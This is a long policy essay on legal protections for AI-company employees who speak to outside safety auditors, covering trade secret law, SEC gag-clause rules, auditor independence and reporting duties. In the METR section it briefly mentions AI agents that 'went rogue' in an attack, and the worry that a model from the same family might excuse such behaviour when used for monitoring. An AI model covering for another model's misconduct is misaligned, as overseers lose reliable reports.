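Congress based the immunity on a draft of law professor Peter Menell's *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). His CLS Blue Sky Blog post *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) explains why the immunity lists only officials and attorneys as recipients. Officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets and attorneys have a duty of confidentiality, so a whistleblower can speak to either without harming the owner's business. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement fits that reasoning quite well. But a court that reads the list as strictly as the Supreme Court read Dodd-Frank in *Digital Realty*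 would not add auditors to it.

The engineer's lawyer could argue that she was reaching the government "indirectly" through the auditor. That argument would be difficult to make in Illinois, where the auditor's report goes to the developer and the state gets a redacted copy. The lawyer could also point out that the statute refers to "an attorney", not "her attorney". If the developer had hired a law firm as its auditor, the engineer might therefore be immune, although it would be odd for her protection to depend on whether the auditor was a lawyer.

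Even people whom the immunity clearly covers may have to fight a lawsuit. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents from its offices in 2016, days after the company's lawyers interviewed him about its claims practices. He gave the documents to his own lawyer, as the immunity allows. The judge still refused to dismiss Unum's trade secret claim, because the court did not yet know what was in the documents or whether Loftus planned to use them for anything else. The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court and destroy any copies. Menell thinks the refusal to dismiss was a mistake, since an immunity is supposed to spare whistleblowers the cost of defending a case.

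The legal news site Mondaq describes a similar ruling against a man named Young, whose employer, Argos, alleged that much of what he took was unrelated to his whistleblower suit. Another court threw out a trade secret claim in 2018, but that employee was already suing her employer.

An engineer can avoid much of this risk by telling the auditor which log to ask for rather than taking it herself. The federal immunity would not protect her if she broke into a system to get it, because the statute, as published by the Government Publishing Office, preserves liability for "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

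### Is the auditor's own promise of secrecy enough?

The auditor will normally sign a confidentiality agreement, which Illinois allows developers to require. This should help the engineer against a trade secret claim, because the developer would find it hard to prove any harm if the agreement bars the auditor from passing the secret to a competitor. Trade secret law also generally punishes disclosure made without the owner's consent. A developer that has hired an auditor and must give it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit has arguably consented to the auditor learning what they contain.

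The agreement helps much less against a claim for breach of contract, because it is the auditor's promise to the developer and does not release the engineer from her own promise. Hers may forbid her to discuss confidential matters with any outsider without a manager's approval. The federal immunity doesn't help here either, because it covers only trade secret law. The employment law firm Ogletree notes that employers can still consider suing for breach of a confidentiality agreement or of an employee's duty of loyalty.

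Confidentiality contracts can also cover more than trade secrets, because their scope depends on what the parties agree, as Hrdy and Seaman point out in the *Yale Law Journal*. For example, the fact that the head of safety has never delayed a release may have no commercial value, but a contract could still make it confidential. A judge might refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds, but the legal scholar Garfield finds that courts do this routinely only in "a few narrow areas".

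Instead of suing, the developer could dismiss the engineer for breaking its information policy, the reason OpenAI gave for firing the three safety researchers in 2026.

The simplest solution is for the audit contract to include the developer's written consent for any worker to tell the auditor anything the auditor is entitled to know. A state could require this consent by law. It can't extend a federal immunity to cover disclosures to auditors, but workers would need that immunity much less if the developer had already agreed to the disclosure. The developer should also have to send the consent to all staff, because workers can't rely on a contract term they have never seen.

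The consent would have to comply with the security protocols that the Illinois General Assembly lets developers impose on auditors, such as on-site reading and limits on note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for model weights or the details of a weapons test. An engineer could bypass them by emailing a test log to the auditor's office, and the developer could fairly object even if the auditor was entitled to read the log in a secure room.

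The precautions that protect trade secrets could also expose the employee. If auditors must work in a room at the developer's offices, her colleagues may see her go in. If auditors can't take their notes away, the developer may be able to read who said what. The Act does not exempt interview notes from the security protocols. An amendment could let auditors meet staff away from the office and keep interview notes elsewhere, under security rules that the developer has approved.

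### A rule against gag clauses

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011. According to the text on FindLaw, the rule forbids anyone from hindering a person who wants to tell SEC staff directly about a possible securities law violation. It expressly forbids enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent this, except for certain agreements about information from the legal representation of a client.

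In 2015, the engineering contractor KBR became the first company the SEC penalised under the rule. KKC's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by the whistleblower's law firm, puts the penalty at $130,000. KBR had made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview with outsiders without the legal department's approval. The SEC did not need to show that the statement had stopped anyone from coming forward, and it knew of no such case. An AI developer could easily ask staff to sign something similar before they meet an auditor.

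The SEC still enforces the rule. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over separation agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed to receive severance pay, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). The company did not admit the SEC's findings. Regulatory Oversight (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, though there were a significant number under his predecessor. A penalty of about $1,000 per agreement would not worry a large AI developer, but having to rewrite its contracts and tell former staff that they are free to talk might worry it more.

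Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, so a developer that stops an engineer from talking to a safety auditor does not break it. An AI law could copy the rule but protect communication with the auditor instead. It should also void any contract term that breaks the rule, because a clause the company can't enforce may still frighten someone who doesn't know it is unenforceable.

The second half of Rule 21F-17 lets the SEC's staff speak directly with an employee who has contacted them, without asking the company's lawyers for permission. An equivalent rule would be useful in audits too, because a developer could not then insist on sending a lawyer to every conversation.

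Developers would also need to tell staff about the rule. The Defend Trade Secrets Act requires employers to mention its immunity in confidentiality agreements, or to refer in them to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't told. An engineer who reads a notice that names only officials and attorneys may well conclude that she shouldn't talk to auditors. A similar rule for audits would require developers to add auditors to the notice.

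### When the developer pays the auditor

Even if the engineer can legally speak to the auditor, she has to trust the auditor with what she says. Illinois bars fees that depend on the audit's results, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different firm the next year. An auditor that wants to keep the client has a reason to omit the engineer's concern from its report, particularly if nobody else knows about it. It also has a reason to name her if an executive who will decide on next year's contract asks who has been complaining.

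METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident in 2026 shows how complicated an outsider's independence can be. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but they accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and used an estimated $400,000 worth (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They needed the models to read more than a thousand very long records of what OpenAI's agents had done.

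Critics can reasonably object that OpenAI supplied both the evidence and the tools for analysing it. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on OpenAI in this way could weaken the investigation. Stan (2026) adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the researchers used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Such a model might miss or excuse behaviour that a different one would flag.

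In METR's defence, it couldn't use the credits to pay salaries, and accepting them was its standard policy, which it disclosed. Without them, the researchers would have had to find the money elsewhere or read far fewer records. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps.

The credits seem less worrying than OpenAI's power to remove non-public information from the published report and METR's dependence on good relations with AI companies. The researchers stated that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. Wijk and colleagues also write that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They were commendably open about this pressure, but a commercial auditor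 with a contract to renew would face it too and might not mention it.

The investigation was about the behaviour of AI agents, and the company's employees helped with it openly. Nothing in the report suggests that METR suppressed an employee's concern or exposed a source. But the investigation raises a practical problem for auditors with confidential sources. If an auditor uses the developer's models to summarise interview notes, the notes pass through the developer's systems. Auditors should use another company's model for this, or run one on their own computers.

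The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. An auditor that passes staff complaints only to management would be an example, since it would give the company an early warning without informing the public.

The law could require auditors to keep a numbered log of every concern that staff raise and what the auditor did about it, which would make it harder to bury a report. The log would contain no names, and the lead auditor would certify that it was complete. A state official could then ask why the auditor had dropped a particular concern. The law could also forbid auditors to reveal a source, or any detail likely to identify one, without that person's consent. California could remove a firm that broke this rule from its register of AI auditors.

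### How a question can give someone away

An auditor can expose a source without naming anyone. Suppose five people know that a safety test lasted only an afternoon. One of them tells the auditor, who the next day asks for the computing log of just that test. If the auditor has met only two of the five, managers who know this have an even chance of guessing the source.

The auditor could avoid this by asking for the logs of all safety tests at the start of every audit. The request would then look the same whether or not anyone had complained. If the auditor has to ask about something more specific, it can wait a few weeks or put the same question to everyone on the team.

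Asking everyone may also produce better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists staff interviews among the ways states could check whether others were following rules on AI, partly because inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. If three people say the test took two weeks and two say it took an afternoon, the auditor can give that disagreement as the reason for requesting the log, which avoids pointing to one person. The paper cautions that the method depends on how well people who are hiding something can lie.

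These precautions take time and don't always work. If only one person knew about the afternoon test, any question about it would identify her. The auditor should then warn her and let her decide whether to go ahead, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### Random audits as cover

The choice of what to audit can also reveal that someone has complained, and choosing the other audits at random gives the employee only a little cover. Suppose an auditor examines five of a developer's 20 safety processes in depth each year, normally at random, but always includes a process that someone has reported. Managers think there is a 20 per cent chance that an engineer has reported a particular process. If the auditor then picks that process, they should raise their estimate to 50 per cent, because the auditor was sure to pick it after a report and had a one-in-four chance of picking it otherwise.

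Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, show how an auditor could guarantee whistleblowers a specific level of plausible deniability. In their model, an auditor receives reports about several targets, which can be whole companies, teams or safety processes, and repeatedly chooses one to audit. The company under audit never sees the reports, but it knows the auditor's method, every choice the auditor makes and nearly everything else about who might have reported what.

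They measure how well the audit choices conceal a report using δ (delta), a number borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much published results reveal about individuals. Adding or removing one report may change the probability of any set of audit choices by at most δ. From this they prove that seeing the choices adds at most δ/2 to the company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone made a particular report. If δ is 0.1 and the company would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly, seeing the choices raises that chance to at most 55 per cent.

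To protect the employee's identity, the auditor could sometimes ignore the reports and choose a target at random. Richter and Kusner show that this gives up almost all the value of the reports. With ten targets and δ at 0.1, the auditor would have to choose at random at least 89 per cent of the time. It would then pick the target with the most reports at most 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it always chose at random.

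Their own method hides the counts instead:

1. The auditor keeps a running count of reports about each target since its last audit.
2. It adds random noise to each count, large enough that one report more or less makes little difference.
3. It audits the target with the highest noisy count.
4. It resets that target's count to zero and starts again.

The method works well only when one target has many more reports than the others. The following figures come from applying the method's formulas to the simplest case, a single choice between two targets with δ at 0.1.

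| Lead of the more-reported target | Chance that noisy counts pick it | Best possible chance with random choice some of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 57% | 60% |
| 5 reports | 81% | 60% |
| 10 reports | 96% | 60% |

The auditor nearly always makes the right choice when the lead is ten reports, but with a lead of one it does little better than chance, and no better than with the simpler method. This is a serious drawback for AI audits, because a skipped test may produce only one report or none. An auditor could choose a larger δ to make better use of a single report, but this would give less protection to the engineer who made it.

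The guarantee also applies to each report separately, so if an engineer makes three reports, the company's possible advantage triples from 5 percentage points to 15. It limits only how often the company guesses correctly on average, so an occasional run of choices could still make it very likely that a particular report was made.

Richter and Kusner assume that the auditor keeps the reports secret, but an engineer may doubt this when the developer pays the auditor. They tested the method only in simulations because they couldn't get data from real audits. They also warn that the method doesn't protect people from leaked access logs, audits with too narrow a scope, or employers who identify a source in some other way. For example, the method would not have hidden the request for the afternoon test's log.

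The method would not help decide which companies to audit in Illinois, since every large developer there must have an audit each year whether or not anyone complains. A fixed annual audit hides the fact that an employee complained better than any random one. The method could be useful to an auditor choosing which teams to examine closely at a very large developer, or to a state agency choosing among many companies.

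### When should the auditor tell the government?

The Illinois Act does not require the auditor to report anything to the state, and the developer may impose confidentiality terms that prevent the auditor from doing so. The Act does require the state to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. An auditor could presumably use it to report such an incident, but a skipped test does not count as one.

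The federal trade secret immunity would partly protect an auditor who reported a violation to the state. It covers "an individual", which includes the lead auditor but may not include the audit firm. The developer could also still sue the firm for breaking its confidentiality agreement. An audit law should therefore void any term that stops an auditor from reporting a violation to the state.

The law could go further and make the auditor report. Congress did this for financial auditors in 1995, when it added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act. The duty increases in steps:

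1. An auditor who learns that a listed company may have broken the law must work out whether it probably did, and how this could affect the accounts.
2. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. The auditor must report to the full board if the violation has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken timely and appropriate action, and this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit opinion or the auditor's resignation.
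4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. An auditor who resigns must still send the report.

Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in a report that it sends to the SEC under these rules.

Reporting in steps, as Section 10A requires, gives the company a chance to fix the problem and involves the SEC only if it doesn't. But the early steps rely heavily on the auditor's judgement. Section 10A was in force in 2008, and Ernst & Young still did not tell Lehman's audit committee about Matthew Lee's warning. The steps also bring in management early, which could expose an employee who was the only possible source.

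An AI version would need a different standard of seriousness, because a skipped weapons test may not affect the developer's accounts. It would also need a faster route for emergencies, since a developer could release a dangerous model while the auditor was waiting for the board. Illinois already gives developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The same limit would suit an auditor who learns of an imminent danger.

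A stricter law could make the auditor pass every concern that staff raise to the government. No auditor could lawfully withhold a report, and the engineer would have a better argument that she was disclosing a secret "indirectly" to the government. But many people who would mention a rushed review to an auditor would not want to start a government inquiry. Under such a law they might say nothing, and the company's lawyers would have a good reason to attend every interview.

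In the earlier model of five employees, if compulsory reporting halved each one's probability of speaking from 0.2 to 0.1, the auditor's chance of hearing about a breach would fall from 67 to 41 per cent. The halving is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much such a duty would discourage AI staff. On these figures, the state would learn of more breaches under compulsory reporting only if auditors would otherwise have passed on fewer than about 61 per cent of those they heard about. In Illinois, where the developer redacts the state's copy of the audit report, the share could easily be lower. But the auditor would still miss more breaches, including some it could have persuaded the developer to fix.

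It seems better to require auditors to pass on confirmed findings than everything staff say. The auditor would check a concern against the records, give the developer a short time to correct any serious breach, and tell the state if the developer did not. The report to the state would describe the breach and the records that prove it, but would not say who first mentioned it, and the developer could not redact it. Auditors should explain this process at the start of each interview, so that staff know beforehand that their remarks could lead to a government report. An engineer who wanted the state to know sooner could still go to it directly. An SEC rule makes this easier in securities cases by giving people who report internally 120 days to take the same information to the agency.

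Once the state has a report, public records law could still expose the source. The Illinois Senate's version of the bill exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30" from freedom-of-information requests. But the provisions on employee reports are in section 20, and section 30 is a general clause about other laws. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, and other exemptions might apply anyway. An engineer worried about her name becoming public would be safer if the legislature corrected the reference.

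## Could other arrangements do the job without a new duty?

Several arrangements could make it safer to talk to an auditor without creating a new duty. The law could treat the auditor as part of the company's own complaints system, or protect people whose reports to an auditor reach the government soon afterwards. Developers could promise not to retaliate, and auditors could refuse to certify any that retaliate. Alternatively, the state could build its own reporting channel, good enough that employees don't need the auditor.

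An alternative to the duty would have to protect an engineer who only answers questions as well as one who volunteers a concern. It would have to bind unwilling developers and give the engineer a remedy if her developer punishes her anyway. It should also keep a public authority informed and make it answerable for what happens next, because otherwise a private auditor and its client could deal with a public danger between themselves.

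### The auditor as the company's own channel

British law already does something like this. Section 43C of the Employment Rights Act, *Disclosure to employer or other responsible person* (1998), covers workers who report to an outsider through a procedure their employer has authorised. The law treats these reports as disclosures to the employer, which are nearly always protected.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal read this clause broadly in July 2025, in *Mrs L Chase v Northern Housing Consortium* (2025). Mrs Chase, the consortium's procurement director, had complained that it was misusing taxpayers' money. The consortium hired external auditors, who found no wrongdoing, though she suspected they had not seen all the evidence. She had also raised further concerns with the auditors. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the appeal tribunal held that the clause could protect these too, even if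 nobody had expressly authorised her to raise anything new. Protection depends on whether the employer set up a procedure that workers could be expected to use for such disclosures. *Whistleblowing protection* (Berkshire, 2025) gives the tribunal's reason, which is that employers could otherwise avoid whistleblowing law by hiring outsiders to investigate.

Chase had not won her case, however. The first tribunal took 13 months to issue its judgment, and Employment Cases Update's *Chase v Northern Housing Consortium* (2025) reports that the appeal judge found the judgment so deficient that a new tribunal had to start again. By then, four years had passed since she resigned.

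The ruling would help an AI engineer in London if her employer told staff to answer an auditor's questions, because a tribunal could easily infer that it had authorised the answers. Authorisation would be harder to infer if she emailed the auditor unprompted. Chase's auditor was investigating her own complaint, so new allegations were very likely, whereas an annual compliance auditor may mainly be there to review minutes. A developer could also weaken the engineer's argument by telling staff in writing to take concerns to the company hotline and not to the auditor. She would still have to show a reasonable belief that her information pointed to a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or something else on the Act's list, and a remark that the head of safety has no real power might not qualify.

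EU law leaves the choice to the company more openly. An auditor who runs a company's internal channel must guarantee independence and confidentiality, according to the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive. The directive requires whoever runs the channel to acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within about three months. These rules are stricter than anything the Illinois Act requires of an auditor who hears a concern. The directive also counts reasonable suspicions as information about a breach, so an engineer could mention a test that seemed too short without proving that it was.

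But a company does not have to appoint its auditor to run the complaints channel, and it probably shouldn't, because the auditor would then be judging its own work whenever it assessed how well the company handles complaints. National practice also varies. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, told the European Commission that the directive's effect had been uneven and asked for minimum standards of enforcement.

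Internal channels may also be riskier than they look. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that about 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, compared with 95 per cent of those in documented retaliation cases. The two figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the real ratio could be quite different. People who report internally are likely to face more retaliation in any case, since an employer can't punish a report it doesn't know about.

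An American state could make the British approach much stronger by treating a report to any auditor hired to check the developer's compliance as a report to the employer. If California added this rule to both of its whistleblower sections, one sentence would bind every developer in the state and give the engineer the remedies she already has for reports to her manager. This is the most attractive alternative, but it is a short version of the non-retaliation duty. It would not cover contractors, or remarks that reveal neither a violation nor a serious danger, because the existing sections do not cover them.

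### A deadline for telling the government

Under an SEC rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021), someone who reports a suspected violation to another authority or to the company's own compliance system has 120 days to give the SEC the same information. If they meet that deadline, the SEC treats the information as having arrived on the date of the first report when it considers whether to pay an award. A colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime therefore doesn't count as having reported first.

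The SEC (2011) adopted this rule as part of a package meant to encourage internal reporting. The package also credits an employee with everything the company finds and reports to the SEC after her internal report, which could increase her award.

The rule concerns money and does not protect anyone from retaliation. Its list includes the PCAOB but not a company's outside auditor. A state would have to adapt the idea by protecting an engineer who reports to the auditor and gives the Attorney General the same information within 120 days, even if the company has already punished her by then.

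Letting an employee send her answer to the state later, with protection backdated to when she gave it to the auditor, would help even if she did not at first see that it mattered. Suppose an employee answers an auditor's question on 1 March and does not think it important. The auditor reports on 15 May, and the company demotes her on 1 June. She now knows that her answer mattered, and has until 29 June to send it to the state and gain protection back to 1 March. If she had to copy in the Attorney General when she answered, she would have no such second chance. The state would also learn of the problem, though perhaps only after the demotion.

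A manager could wait until 30 June, so a careful engineer would file with the state anyway, and the Attorney General could receive many trivial answers from people who only wanted protection. Others would miss the deadline. In a 2025 award case, the SEC found that a claimant had failed to meet the rule because the submission came more than 120 days after a news reporter had given information to another agency. An employee trying to protect their job could just as easily lose track of when the period began.

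Making protection depend on a filing that adds nothing to the audit would also be odd. If the engineer gave the auditor an honest answer, the company's reason for punishing her is just as bad on day 121 as on day 119.

### Promises in policies and contracts

A developer could promise not to punish staff for talking to auditors without waiting for a legislature to act. The promise could cover voluntary evaluators, employees in every country and remarks that don't concern a legal violation.

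Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have done this to different extents. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) is the most detailed. It covers employees and contractors, lists failure to follow the company's safety framework as a valid concern, and bans retaliation for "participating in an investigation". It also says that staff are always free to report to an "outside authority", but it describes these authorities as regulators, law enforcement, legislatures and other government bodies, and doesn't mention outside auditors or evaluators.

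An employee who talked to an auditor could argue that an audit is an investigation, since the policy doesn't specify whose investigations it means. The company could reply that a routine audit is not an investigation. It could also point out that the policy elsewhere lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI fired three safety researchers about eight months after the policy's date, in a dispute over the handling of sensitive information. The policy did not make clear to their colleagues when talking to an outside investigator would count as misconduct.

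In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. As AIWI describes it, reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Research partners and evaluation organisations can apparently use the channel, and the company promises external reviews of how well the policy works, but the recipients AIWI names are all insiders.

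Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies. AIWI still listed it among the companies without one in January 2026. Google's *Code of Conduct* commits in general terms to prohibiting retaliation. Unpublished policies may go further. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least one company included an "external/independent third party" among the permitted recipients of reports. That could mean an auditor or, just as well, the firm that runs the hotline.

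None of this helps much if the employee can't enforce it. American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that isn't illegal, and employment contracts usually state this. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) credits OpenAI with progress on 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, but warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the policy says it does and the employment contract doesn't disclaim it. OpenAI's policy doesn't tell employees that the promise may be voluntary.

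Putting the promise in the audit contract raises a different problem, because the engineer is not a party to it. California law lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for her benefit, but only until the parties cancel it. The auditor could sue, but it has little reason to sue a paying client over someone else's job. A useful clause would name workers as beneficiaries, let them sue, override any disclaimer in their employment contracts, and prevent the parties from cancelling the clause after a worker has been interviewed.

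Evaluators may have enough bargaining power to ask companies not to punish the employees they interview. METR (2025) drew on interviews with key Anthropic employees when it reviewed the company's assessment of sabotage risk. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to give METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. Companies that accepted those terms might well agree to protect interviewees too.

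Companies could promise to protect employees who report to auditors, but the companies whose employees most need that promise are the most likely to refuse. A state could require developers to include the promise in their frontier AI frameworks. In Illinois, the Attorney General could then act on a broken promise, but the employee still couldn't sue over it.

### Making the certificate depend on it

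Most developers want a favourable report from their auditor, and the auditor could withhold one from any company that had punished staff for talking to it. As with the Joint Commission's similar condition for hospitals, though, this sanction may be too severe to use over a single dismissal.

A milder version comes from accounting, where an auditor can qualify its opinion or decline to give one if a client stops it from collecting enough evidence. A safety auditor could treat retaliation the same way. If a developer fired an engineer two weeks after her interview, the auditor could state in its report that it no longer considered interviews at the company reliable. It would only need to explain why her colleagues might now be less candid, without proving why the company fired her. The statement would fit in the methodology section that the Illinois Act already requires.

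A qualified report would embarrass a developer and perhaps cost it money. Brundage and colleagues want governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing, with particularly strong ones for health and defence. A developer that sells to a defence ministry might worry more about a qualified report than about one employee's lawsuit.

But the developer pays the auditor and can replace it, so the condition would need to be the same whichever firm the developer hired. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also propose a programme to accredit auditors and a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. A clause on retaliation would fit easily into the standard terms. California could do something similar through its register, by allowing registered auditors to work only for developers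 that had signed such a clause.

Even a well-run version gives the dismissed engineer nothing, since she has lost her job and her shares whether or not the company loses a certificate. Her colleagues could also become less sympathetic, because their shares might fall when the auditor published its doubts. Much retaliation would come too late to affect that year's report, because managers often learn what staff told the auditor only by reading the report.

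### Should only public bodies receive these reports?

There is a good case against protecting reports to auditors at all. A warning about a dangerous AI model concerns the public, so it should go to someone with the power to act on it. A public authority can open an investigation, demand evidence and prosecute, while an auditor can only include the warning in a report, where the developer may redact it.

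Public bodies also have to answer for what they do with a warning. Under the EU directive, an authority must follow up diligently and normally give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If it lacks the power to deal with the breach, it must pass the report to an authority that has it. Legislators can question officials who ignore a report, whereas an auditor who ignores one may have to answer only to a client that wanted it ignored. The directive's preamble also gives examples of cases that authorities are better placed to handle than the company, such as when the person ultimately responsible is involved or someone could destroy the evidence. In both cases, an employee has good reason to avoid an auditor who would have to put the allegation to management.

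Protecting reports to auditors could also reduce the number that reach the state, because an engineer who has told the auditor may feel that she has done her part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten employees know of serious breaches and three would go to the state if that were their only protected outside option. If the law also protected reports to auditors, one of those three might go to the auditor instead, along with four who would otherwise have told nobody. The state would then receive two direct reports rather than three, and fewer reports overall unless auditors passed on at least one in five of theirs. Illinois does not require auditors to pass on any reports.

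Supporters of this approach would improve government reporting channels instead. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested that handling reports properly is "perhaps even more important" than protecting the people who make them. They recommended a secure state hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for processing, sharing and acting on reports. Without one, they expected that there would be no clear chain of command and officials might overlook critical information. A secure office would also reassure developers that their trade secrets would not leak to competitors.

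In late November 2025, the European AI Office opened a whistleblower channel to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers connected with AI providers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts documents and anonymous reports in any EU language. Its secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who is answering. A technically skilled official could use the inbox to conduct something like an interview, which removes one of the auditor's main advantages over a hotline.

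The tool launched without full legal protection for its users. A Commission statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* warned that the law did not yet protect users from retaliation for breaking non-disclosure agreements, and that the Whistleblower Directive would cover reports only from 2 August 2026. For the first eight months, users had to rely largely on anonymity. American employees have less protection even now. AIWI tells them they may qualify for SEC protection and should see a lawyer before contacting the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco can send the Office a report, but SB 53 does not list the Office as a recipient.

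Public authorities can fail too. The SEC received warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud for years before the scheme collapsed in 2008. That is a reason to improve public channels, not to send reports to auditors instead.

Government-only reporting is weak mainly because private auditors would still review developers' compliance. In Illinois they will do so from 2028, however good the state's hotline is. If they question an engineer, she has to answer, refuse or lie, and a law that protects only reports to the state gives her a reason not to answer fully. Government-only protection would make more sense if public inspectors did the audits, because the existing clauses on public investigations could then protect her answers without a special rule for auditors. But that would mean replacing the private audit system that Illinois has just created.

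### What can work together

| Arrangement | Protects answers in interviews? | Binds an unwilling developer? | Gives the employee a remedy? | Keeps a public authority answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor as authorised channel | Often, if they reveal wrongdoing | Only if the law removes its choice | Yes | No |
| Protection for reports that reach the state in 120 days | Only if the employee files in time | Yes | Yes, if extended to retaliation | Yes, for what reaches the state |
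| Promises in policies and contracts | If the wording covers them | No | Doubtful | No |
| Condition of certification | Indirectly | If it needs the certificate | No | Only if the state supervises auditors |
| Government-only reporting | Only if public inspectors ask the questions | Yes | Yes, for reports to the state | Yes |
| Non-retaliation duty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |

The duty does best on the first three tests but fails the fourth, because an auditor could receive a protected report and never tell the government. It therefore needs a strong government channel beside it, and probably a rule that auditors tell the government about serious breaches that the developer doesn't fix. The EU directive lets people go to a public authority without first reporting internally, and a non-retaliation law should likewise let employees go to the government without first reporting to the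 auditor.

The 120-day idea could also be a useful addition. A state that paid awards to AI whistleblowers could treat the day an engineer told the auditor as the day she told the state. She would then lose nothing by letting the auditor check the facts first. Her protection from retaliation would not depend on meeting the deadline.

Contract terms can protect workers for some of the time before a duty takes effect, and can cover evaluators whom no statute mentions. An auditor negotiating its first Illinois engagement for 2028 could ask the developer for a promise not to retaliate that workers can enforce, and for the right to report any retaliation it learns of. If the developer refused, the auditor would have useful information about the company before starting interviews.

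All the proposals here can be combined with the duty except a rule that protects reports made outside the company only if they go to public bodies.
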